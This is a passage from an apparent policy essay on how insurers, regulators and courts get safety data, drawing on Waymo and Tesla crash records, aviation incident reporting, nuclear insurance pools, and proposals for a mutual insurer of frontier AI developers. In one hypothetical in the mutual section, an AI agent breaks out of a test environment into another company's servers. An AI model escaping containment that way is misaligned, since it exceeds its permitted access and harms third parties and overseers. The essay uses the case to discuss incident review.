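Jang tried to estimate Waymo's crash rate from public data, as an insurer would. The 648 crashes came from NHTSA, but Jang had to estimate the mileage by interpolating between Waymo's announcements of 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, then dividing the total among four cities. Jang says the true mileage could be anywhere from 100 million to 130 million, which would put the crash rate between about 5.0 and 6.5 per million miles.

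The next step was to decide how far to trust each city's own record. Jang used a credibility formula that takes account of real differences between cities as well as random noise:

Z = E ÷ (E + K)

E is the city's mileage. K is larger when each city's results vary more from one period to the next, and smaller when the cities truly differ more from one another. Jang's weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, so a city's own record makes up half of the estimate only once Waymo has driven that far there. Phoenix, with 46.6 million miles, gets a weight of 0.46, and Austin, with 7.3 million, gets 0.12.

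Jang's crash forecasts for cities that Waymo hasn't entered are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are all around 1, though the lowest rate in the four cities where Waymo already operates is 2.9. The forecasts seem to omit the effect of the software version that nearly all of Waymo's cars were running, so an insurer that relied on them would probably charge too little.

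Better public data would fix some of this. About 99% of the crashes carry the same version label, so the data can't show the effect of individual updates. Jang also warns that setting a real price requires liability claims data, because crash reports include collisions that were someone else's fault. Waymo and its insurers have both kinds of information, while an outsider has only a press release and a spreadsheet.

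### What Waymo and Tesla disclose

Waymo publishes its mileage and leaves enough detail in its crash narratives that IIHS was able to classify them. No law requires it to publish the mileage, so it could stop if its safety record got worse.

Tesla publishes less data that outsiders can use. For years it has reported average miles per crash for its driver-assistance software, but it has mainly counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint. It also has not broken down the miles in a way that would let anyone adjust for road type. In 2025 it claimed confidentiality for its robotaxi crash narratives as well. The IIHS method requires both mileage and narratives, so it could not have produced a comparable rate for those cars.

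Tesla may have a legitimate reason for this, since a rival could learn from a detailed narrative how its software behaves, and NHTSA's order lets companies make that claim. That reason is much weaker for mileage. IIHS, quoted by Jergler, concludes that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The federal government was working on safety requirements for autonomous vehicles in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Those requirements would be an obvious place to make companies report their miles.

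### Benavides v. Tesla

When the company won't share its records, an injured person can try to get them through a lawsuit. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when it hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo. The family sued Tesla in April 2021, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

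McGee had dropped a phone and was reaching for it when the car ran a stop sign, so there was a strong case for blaming the driver. The case against Tesla depended on what the software had detected. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* recounts that the software had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

The plaintiffs nearly had to do without that evidence. When they sought the recording the car had made around the time of the collision, Tesla told them it could not find one, according to press reports of the trial. An outside specialist hired by their lawyers extracted data from the car's Autopilot computer showing that the car had sent the recording to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged having a copy, called the failure to find it a mistake and denied hiding anything.

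In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla owed $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages, meant to punish the company rather than compensate anyone. A robotaxi fleet that faced a verdict that large every 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had covered by February 2026, would pay $1.22 a mile. The underwriter in Insurance Business was worried about this sort of loss.

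Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. APCIA, the insurers' association that had warned about carmakers controlling vehicle data, joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* in support of Tesla. The two positions are compatible because insurers want carmakers' data and also want smaller product-liability verdicts, many of which they pay for.

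The lawsuit brought out the evidence, but only for one crash and more than six years after it. It also depended on luck, because the wrecked car still contained a second copy of the data, which most AI cases will lack. Someone harmed by a chatbot may have kept the transcript, but the developer's internal records of how the model was behaving that day are usually stored only on the developer's servers.

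### Britain: the insurer pays first

In Britain, the victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated car has to compensate the victim directly if the car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Suppose a software fault causes an injury that costs £1 million. The insurer pays the victim, investigates, and claims the money back from the manufacturer. If the claim succeeds, the manufacturer bears the entire loss, as a self-insured company would, but an outside insurer has a record of what happened and what it cost. After a hundred such accidents involving several insurers, the insurers could pool their records, even though the manufacturer had borne the cost of every claim.

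The weak point is the second step. An insurer needs data from the car to establish who or what was in control, as the law firm Kennedys' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. Without that data, it may have to absorb a loss that the manufacturer ought to bear, or wrongly treat the human as the driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes particular companies answerable for how an automated vehicle drives and protects the human from prosecution for what the car does while driving itself, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. But Kennedys notes that the Act leaves the details of insurers' access to data to later regulations.

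Much of the 2024 Act is not yet in force:

| Part of the scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays the victim and can recover from the party at fault (2018 Act) | In force |
| Permits for automated passenger services, with rules on collecting and sharing information (2024 Act) | Mostly in force since May 15, 2026 |
| Limits on marketing a car as self-driving (2024 Act) | From January 7, 2027 |
| Authorisation of vehicles and the companies answerable for them, and mandatory data-sharing (2024 Act) | Expected in 2027 |

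The dates for permits and marketing come from Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. HCR Law (2026) expects the rest of the framework "sometime in 2027". Even the 2018 Act has had little practical use, because it applies only to vehicles on a government list, and the government had still not listed any in 2025.

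The British scheme also assumes that the insurer and the manufacturer are separate companies. If a carmaker insured its own cars, as Tesla does for some American drivers, the victim would still be paid promptly, but the insurer would be recovering the money from another part of the same group, and the claim file would stay inside that group.

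## Aviation: shared incident reports that insurers and courts mostly cannot use

More than fifty years ago, airlines ran into the problem of safety records that stay inside one company. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

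Insurers couldn't have passed on the warning either, because nobody files a claim for a near miss. Regulators and airlines have since built several systems to collect reports of such events. Most encourage reporting by promising to keep the details from outsiders.

### Accident reports that anyone can read

Very little about crashes themselves is kept secret. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates them and publishes its findings. Its report on the January 2025 collision that killed 67 people, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), is more than 280 pages long and names the companies and government bodies involved.

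An insurer can read all of this, but it can't take part in the investigation. Airlines and manufacturers may contribute technical staff, but not anyone who represents insurers or claimants. Federal law also keeps the Board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. Courts admit the facts the Board's investigators collect, so lawyers can build their own case from the same evidence.

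### From a pilot's report to a safety alert

In 1975 America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting safety incidents. After six months the programme had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive the reports, presumably because it could also punish pilots. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over in April 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and soon received about 400 reports a month. The FAA also offered strong immunity, so the increase doesn't show how much NASA's independence mattered by itself.

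Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can all report incidents. If they do so within 10 days, the FAA won't fine them or suspend their licence, even if it finds that they broke a rule. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this applies only if the violation was accidental and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

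Two NASA analysts read each incident report within five working days of its arrival. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends a notice without names to whoever can fix the problem. In 2023, it sent one to Los Angeles International Airport about a stretch of pavement that was closed to aircraft and marked with a painted X, which pilots could apparently miss in bad weather.

An analyst may also call the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and removes the same identifying information from its electronic files. If the report merits full analysis, NASA adds a coded version to a public database. It destroys the original report, so a court can't later order NASA to produce it.

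The airport replied that the marking met the official standard, but that it would repaint the X larger and closer to the runway edge. NASA has no power to order repairs, so the airport didn't have to do anything. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports.

The public database helps people find hazards but is unreliable for measuring how common they are. The FAA warns that most reports are unverified and many events go unreported, so the database is generally unsuitable for studying trends. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots have heard of the immunity.

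### Employee reports and flight recorders

Airlines also run reporting schemes under an FAA programme called the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A pilot's report goes to a committee of managers, union representatives and safety regulators, which decides whether to accept it. The airline can't discipline anyone based on an accepted report, but it can investigate the event and correct whatever caused it. Air traffic controllers have a similar scheme.

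People can report only what they notice and are willing to admit. Many airlines therefore collect data from their aircraft's recorders after routine flights, a practice American airlines call flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). The data can show, for example, that a collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, even if the pilots did not report it. It also covers flights on which nothing went wrong, so the airline can measure its exposure. PSA Airlines, whose plane was in the 2025 collision, reports its safety data as a rate per 10,000 flights, according to the NTSB.

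Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations keeps much of what airlines and their staff volunteer to the FAA out of public view. Under eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected*, the FAA can protect a type of information only if it finds that people provide the information voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, that it helps the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with that job. The FAA then refuses freedom-of-information requests for the information, and releases it under subpoena only if the FAA and the submitter agree or a court orders its release.

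Other government agencies can get protected information for a safety or security reason if they promise in writing to keep it confidential. The underlying statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, extends the disclosure ban to anyone who receives the information from the FAA.

Part 193 binds the FAA, not the airline, so an injured passenger can still ask a court for the airline's own copy. Federal courts have disagreed about whether to protect these reports. One court gave American Airlines' ASAP reports some protection after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, but another declined to protect Comair's after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky. A pilot who files a report today can't be sure it will stay out of a lawsuit.

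### Pools that only contributors can use

One airline may have too few reports to reveal a pattern, just as one insurer may have too few claims. Since 2007, American airlines have been able to send their reports to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which the FAA oversees. MITRE, a non-profit research company, removes identifying details, combines the records and gives participants summaries to compare with their own figures.

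ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. According to the NTSB, it has access to hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million. An airline can learn from ASIAS that it has a certain kind of event unusually often. A pure captive can't give its owner that comparison, but a self-insured company could get it from a pool like this one without buying insurance.

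Only organisations that contribute data may use the confidential part of the pool, and even the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, gets restricted access. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request information only in connection with particular accidents involving US airlines. The ASIAS executive board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from the answer.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, built a worldwide pool of anonymised incident reports called STEADES, which it has since replaced with a newer exchange. Participating airlines could compare their rates of various incidents with the pool's average. As in the United States, an airline gained access by contributing its own records. This gave airlines a reason to join but excluded insurers.

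### Europe's list of who may ask

The EU makes much of this reporting compulsory. *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report within 72 hours events that may pose a significant risk. Their employer generally has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. National authorities then have 30 days to copy the report, without personal details, to the European Central Repository, which aviation regulators and accident investigators throughout the EU can search.

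Everyone else has to apply, and the annexes to *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) list who may do so. The list includes manufacturers, airlines, airport service providers, training organisations and universities that study aviation safety, but not insurers. The application form also restricts the data to flight safety purposes and prohibits using it to attribute blame or liability or for commercial purposes. That would prevent an insurer from using the data to set premiums even if it could apply.

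The EU therefore admits one kind of independent risk assessor, the safety researcher, and excludes another. Researchers also get limited data. EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation* explains that applicants get totals or anonymised records unless the events involve their own equipment, operations or field of activity. Even records from their own field are anonymised when they concern somebody else's operations. A researcher could count runway incursions but probably couldn't find out which airlines had the most. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* also rules out using the exchange to set benchmarks for safety performance.

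EASA also reads the regulation as forbidding authorities to give reports to the press or, in most cases, to judicial authorities. If there is a formal accident investigation, the justice authorities can order disclosure when they judge that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. The regulation doesn't protect people who deliberately break the rules or ignore an obvious and serious risk, and national law governs victims' right to sue.

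### What insurers can use

| Record | What an insurer can get |
|---|---|
| NTSB accident reports | The full published report |
| ASRS | The public database, with identifying details removed |
| Airline employee reports and flight data | Whatever the airline agrees to show |
| ASIAS | None of the confidential data |
| European Central Repository | Published summaries |
| STEADES | Published analyses |

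Anyone can ask NASA to search ASRS for reports on a subject. NASA's count of these requests from 2014 to 2023 includes 58 from the FAA, 43 from airlines, 34 from the NTSB and 12 from the media, but has no category for insurers. Some requests from insurers may have been counted under "other", and insurers can also search the database online without asking NASA. Still, they show little sign of using it. This isn't surprising, because an insurer pricing one airline's policy needs that airline's record, and the database doesn't identify the airline involved.

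Insurers can manage without the confidential reports because they have other information. American airlines must carry liability insurance and report how many flights they operate, so insurers have claims and a measure of exposure. They also have a public account of why most serious accidents happened. Before offering a price, an insurer can ask an airline about its flight data. If the airline refuses, as its agreements with its pilots may require, the insurer can charge more or decline the business.

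### Whether reporting made flying safer

NASA supports its case for ASRS with examples of alerts that led to fixes. Besides the marking in Los Angeles, the FAA said it would correct two charts after an alert pointed out that they showed a holding pattern running in different directions. In another of NASA's success stories, from Charlotte, the airport already knew about the problem. The examples show that reports can lead to specific fixes, but NASA chose which examples to present, and nobody can tell how many accidents the fixes prevented.

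A much bigger number comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions that began work in the late 1990s. It claims that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The figure compares two periods, with no control group of similar airlines that went without the team's recommendations. The FAA gives part of the credit to new aircraft, new regulations and other activities. Airlines also installed better terrain-warning systems during that decade because the FAA required them.

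It is hard to credit confidential reporting with most of the fall, because ASIAS started only in 2007, near the end of the period, and ASRS had already been running for 22 years when the period began. Employee reports and flight-data programmes spread during the period and probably helped, but the team's early work relied heavily on investigations of past accidents, which were already public. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one more or one fewer can noticeably change the percentage.

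### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. The helicopter was on a charted route along the river's east bank, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. According to the NTSB, a helicopter over the shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach, and less if it flew farther out over the water.

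Afterwards, investigators went through the records of earlier encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport:

| Record | Encounters | Average per year | Who could read it before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports, 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 0.9 | Anyone |
| Controllers' mandatory reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 8 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Pilots' ASAP reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 18 | Each airline; ASIAS |
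| Collision-avoidance commands in airlines' flight data, 2021 to 2024 | 78 | 20 | Each airline; ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 | FAA and ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically, same period | 85 | 26 | FAA and ASIAS |

The rows overlap, and none is a count of near-collisions. Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, because controllers often let pilots keep clear of each other by sight. Even so, someone reading only the public reports would have found less than one close call a year.

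In one of those public reports, from April 2024, a pilot who had been landing on another runway at the airport said that a helicopter had come within about 300 feet and that air traffic control had given no warning. The pilot asked for better separation from helicopters flying along the river. A reader of ASRS could have learned from this report what might go wrong, but not that radar was recording hundreds of encounters a month.

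Outsiders could also buy records of the positions that aircraft broadcast, but the Black Hawk wasn't broadcasting its position that night, so these records, too, lacked data that people needed.

The pooled data could mislead even people who had access to it. Between February 2020 and February 2025, collision-avoidance systems issued 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with 21.7 nationally. The airport ranked 114th of 257. But these systems don't issue commands to a descending plane below 900 feet, because they would produce too many false alarms. The comparison therefore left out the last part of the approach, where the collision happened. The FAA also combined all of the airport's traffic in its routine analyses and didn't examine helicopters separately.

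The FAA had most of the data and didn't act on it, so secrecy can't be the main explanation. A near miss in 2013 had led controllers at the airport to form a helicopter working group, which proposed moving or removing the route. That didn't happen, and members recalled no explanation from senior management. The group also asked for warnings on pilots' charts where conflicts were most likely. The FAA refused, partly because its charting rules reserved such "hotspots" for hazards on the ground.

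An automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them classified none as a near-collision, even though pilots and controllers had reported several close calls. A former safety specialist at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower look bad. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes the NTSB's probable cause finding, which includes the FAA's failure to regularly review the route and available data and its failure to act on recommendations.

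Restricted access did make the problem harder to notice. Price (2026) told the Board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that helicopter operators didn't know their aircraft had set off collision-avoidance commands in passing planes. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. PSA belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see the radar-based counts, and its own safety reviews found no heightened risk of a collision with helicopters. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS, and its own database contained no near misses at the airport.

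The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. This shouldn't make pilots less candid, because radar records close encounters whether or not pilots report them. The FAA already had these radar records, so it didn't need to promise secrecy to get them. Airlines' flight data is a harder case, because airlines could stop contributing it if the FAA published it.

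### Confidential reports beside public ones

When a pilot tells NASA about a near miss, insurers lose little of the information they had before. NASA's promise protects only the person who made the report. If the same mistake later causes a crash, the pilot's immunity doesn't cover the accident, the airline's insurer still receives claims from injured passengers, and the NTSB investigates in public.

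A self-insured AI developer would hold the records of both its near misses and its paid losses. The voluntary, anonymised AI incident database that Trout and colleagues propose, modelled on ASRS, might reveal some of the near misses. Airlines have always operated with both claims records and public investigations, so their experience provides no evidence that such a database could replace either.

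## Nuclear power: insurers that inspect, and the mutual proposed for AI

The owners of American nuclear plants would jointly pay for almost all of the public's losses in a very large accident, so the industry mostly insures itself. Insurers still send engineers to inspect the plants and can charge higher premiums based on what the engineers find. The best-developed proposal for insuring frontier AI developers borrows heavily from this arrangement.

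### Three layers of cover

Trout explains that utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers didn't want to sell. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what operators could owe the public after an accident, required them to carry insurance, and provided government coverage for losses above that insurance.

The first layer is $500 million of ordinary liability insurance for each site. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, the only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of US insurers and reinsurers. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. The American Nuclear Society notes that the limit rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. ANI describes it as a lifetime limit for the site that does not renew each year.

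If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally, up to a maximum for each reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this second layer a "self-insurance system" and gives the maximum as $158 million. With 95 reactors, that comes to

95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion

The two layers together provide about $15.5 billion. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives a total of more than $16 billion, probably because it includes a 5% surcharge that owners pay if a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help. This is a weaker commitment than an insurance policy, although Trout and colleagues treat the government as a third layer of insurance.

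Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public. ANI pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners share the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A utility a thousand miles away pays as much per reactor as the one that had the accident, so it has good reason to care how other utilities run their plants. A careless utility has less reason to worry about this part of the bill, because the others pay nearly all of it, but it would also lose a very expensive reactor.

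A separate insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers much of what the utility itself would lose, including damage to the plant and the cost of buying electricity elsewhere during a long shutdown. NEIL is a mutual, so the utilities that buy its policies also own it. Federal rules require operators to have at least $1.06 billion per site available to stabilise and decontaminate a damaged reactor, and operators usually meet this requirement with insurance from NEIL.

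### Inspections and ratings

ANI has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. They inspect each site and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that the ratings correlate with NRC reports and with a safety index kept by the operators' own institute. This suggests the ratings reflect real differences in safety, although ANI can read the NRC's reports, so its ratings aren't independent of them.

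The surcharge can't be much of a deterrent on its own. A hypothetical 20% surcharge would cost the average one-reactor site $220,000 a year, while a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year. The inspectors probably get more of their influence from the licence. An operator has to show the NRC that it can pay for the first layer, and ANI is the only pool that sells the insurance. The Act (text on OpenJurist) also allows self-insurance, but on the NRC's terms, so an operator in dispute with ANI would still have to satisfy the NRC's engineers.

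Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit the plants every couple of years and grade them. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the chief executives of other utilities and with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which takes them into account when it sets premiums.

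Reddy, in a newsletter on insurance and AI, attributes INPO's creation partly to the shared assessments, since one operator's negligence could cost all the others money. The assessments may have helped, but Congress had added them in 1975, and the operators set up INPO only after an accident frightened them.

INPO keeps its findings confidential, as the airlines' data pool does, but NEIL receives them and can use them to set premiums. Aviation insurers can't use the confidential part of the airlines' pool. The utilities own NEIL, so they have less to fear from telling it the truth.

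The NRC stations its own inspectors at the plants and publishes most of their reports, so the public doesn't have to rely on the industry's word even though INPO keeps its grades private. The NRC also works openly with INPO, and the two prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) together. If frontier developers copied INPO without anything like the NRC, the public would have to rely on the developers' word.

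### How well insurers priced a meltdown

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) uses nuclear power to answer the common objection that nobody can insure AI catastrophes without loss data. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government study at the time, the Rasmussen Report of 1975, had put the figure at one in 20,000. A study published by the NRC in 1992 reviewed the accident record and, according to Trout, found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth. Trout calls their pricing "remarkably accurate".

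The estimate is shakier than it sounds, because a premium isn't a forecast. Take an invented premium of $250,000 for $100 million of cover. If all of it went towards paying for one kind of accident, and that accident always used up the whole policy, the implied frequency would be

$250,000 ÷ $100 million = 1 in 400

But if half the premium paid for inspections, smaller claims, profit and a margin for uncertainty, the insurers would have expected an accident only once in 800 reactor-years. Insurers usually add a large margin when a risk is new, as Trout says elsewhere in the paper. The premium of a cautious insurer with no special insight would also have implied an accident rate well above the Rasmussen figure.

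There were also very few accidents to compare the estimates with. One accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true frequency anywhere from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 16,000 reactor-years. The accident does count against the Rasmussen figure, which implied about a 2% chance of an accident that early, but it hardly shows that the insurers' estimate was right. The study also appeared two years after Three Mile Island, and any premium set after the accident would have reflected it.

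The later record looks worse for the insurers' figure. American reactors have had no meltdown since 1979. At today's number of reactors, that is about 4,500 reactor-years, in which a frequency of 1 in 400 would have produced around 11 accidents. The obvious reply is that the plants became safer, and Trout says that critical safety incidents fell by more than a factor of ten. But then the price of cover should have fallen too. Applying the same crude method to the 2025 premium gives

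$1.1 million ÷ $500 million = 1 in 455

which is almost the same answer as in 1981. Either the insurers haven't noticed four decades of improvement, which seems unlikely, or premiums are a poor guide to what insurers believe about meltdowns.

The record shows only that nuclear insurers were right to distrust the official estimate in the 1970s, and that they have made money ever since while passing less of the risk to reinsurers. They did this with a firm limit on their losses. According to Trout, ANI's maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation, so its members have never had to price the worst accidents.

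Trout argues that AI risk should be easier to price than nuclear risk, because testers can attack a live model cheaply but can't deliberately melt down a reactor. This is an advantage, but such tests can only show how a model fails, not how often it will fail in use, and a new model may make last year's results obsolete. For now, insurers seem to want a high premium for this uncertainty. Those Trout spoke to might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with the roughly 0.2% that ANI charges.

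### A mutual for frontier developers

Trout's 2025 paper proposes a law that would require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover. The policy couldn't exclude what insurers normally exclude, such as biological weapons attacks or critical infrastructure failures. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength, and a pure captive wouldn't count, for reasons of incentives and independence.

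Trout contrasts this with a broader mandate for, say, $100 million of cover against all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would probably compete to sell that cover, but they would have little reason to study catastrophes, since $100 million is the most they could lose. They could start with a cheap policy and wait for claims. An insurer selling a $2 billion policy against a disaster that has never happened couldn't wait, so it would have to work out in advance how the disaster might occur.

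Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, with each paying premiums based on its risk and its level of activity. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool like ANI, but the pool would charge more. Trout and colleagues would add reinsurance and a government backstop, but they expect the developers to supply most of the money. The mutual would therefore be another form of self-insurance. Unlike with a pure captive, each developer's rivals would also own the insurer and would lose money if it overlooked a problem.

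In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) give the proposed mutual three jobs: enforcing standards, running peer reviews of incidents and pooling safety research. They complain that most lawsuits now end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The company develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers, according to their *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, and a mutual might want to buy all of these.

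Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks out of a test environment and gets into another company's servers, but does little damage. Today the developer can investigate and keep the results private. If it belonged to the mutual, it might have to report the incident and let a team that includes rival developers' engineers examine the logs. The team would identify the cause, and within months the mutual could require every member to fix the same weakness before renewing its policy, even if nobody had filed a claim. The developer's premium would rise if it had ignored earlier advice.

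If the mutual handled information as INPO and NEIL do, access would change roughly like this:

| Record | With a pure captive | With the mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Full file on a serious incident | The developer | The developer and the review team |
| Cause and recommended fix | The developer | All members |
| Each developer's safety rating | The developer, if its captive produces one | The mutual, and perhaps rival members |
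| Ordinary product claims | The developer | The developer, unless the mutual asks for them |
| Loss rate for the whole industry | Nobody | The mutual, which could publish it |

An auditor or safety researcher who didn't work for the mutual would gain very little from most of these changes. The public might learn that a developer had lost its cover, and could perhaps read the mutual's standards and accounts, but not the incident files behind them. A mutual that covers only catastrophes (the fourth row) should receive hardly any claims, so it would have to learn from near misses and tests. Even if it did its job well, it might never collect the thousands of ordinary claims that an actuary needs to measure how often losses occur.

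In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme ones. This arrangement would record more failures than Trout's proposal, which would leave routine losses to the market. Trout's approach may be enough to keep developers careful, but it doesn't help anyone count failures.

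Whichever design it chose, a legislature could require the insurer to publish more. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones. Insurers in the United States already file their prices and policy wording with state regulators, so mandatory disclosure wouldn't be new to them.

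Anonymous totals would be harder to arrange because there are few AI developers. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses in an imagined terrorist attack. AI Frontiers describes how a statistical contractor combines the answers and removes the names before the Treasury sees them. That works with hundreds of insurers. But if three developers reported a total of 30 serious incidents, one with 10 would know that its two rivals had 20 between them, and it might well guess the split.

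### Whether insurers make anyone safer

The case for the mutual depends on insurers being able to act as regulators, and legal scholars have debated for years whether they can. Trout traces the optimistic view to Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, who point out that an insurer judges precautions, monitors customers and investigates losses, much as a government agency does. Unlike an agency, an insurer loses money when it does this work badly.

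Weil uses that last point against a rival proposal to have developers choose and pay a licensed private auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, which gave the agencies a strong motive to please them. An auditor that passes a dangerous model may lose its reputation, but an insurer that does so has to pay the victims.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the leading sceptics, argue among other things that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million teaching a customer to reduce its expected losses from $10 million to $6 million a year. A competitor that spent nothing can then offer the same customer a policy for $6.5 million. The first insurer has to match that price, so it will struggle to recover the $1 million. Insurers that foresee this will spend less on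 prevention and may settle for a checklist.

The reply is that ANI has no competitor to undercut it and inspects plants closely. Abraham and Schwarcz themselves accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses, so the two camps disagree less about a nuclear-style insurer than about insurance in general. But a monopoly might become lax or overcharge customers who can't leave, and a mutual avoids these problems only if its members monitor it.

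Insurers can also cut their costs by making harm harder to prove. Trout concedes that lawyers working for cyber insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The resulting claims file may record what a loss cost but not why it happened.

Trout reports mixed evidence on whether insurance improves safety. Cover for small, frequent pollution seems in some studies to have made companies more careless, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to have made them more careful. Trout also credits insurers with some of the 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, and with much of the improvement at nuclear plants. Both claims are hard to test because roads, medicine and federal rules improved over the same century,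 and the NRC, INPO and the insurers were all pressing the same nuclear operators after Three Mile Island.

For AI, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout answers that even a crude premium, based on a developer's size and the industries it serves, would make it more expensive to release models widely and might slow the race between developers. That is plausible, but two developers of equal size serving the same industries would pay the same premium, even if one was safer. The premium would give neither a reason to take more care, and outsiders could learn nothing about the developers' safety by comparing their premiums.

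### Where AI differs from nuclear power

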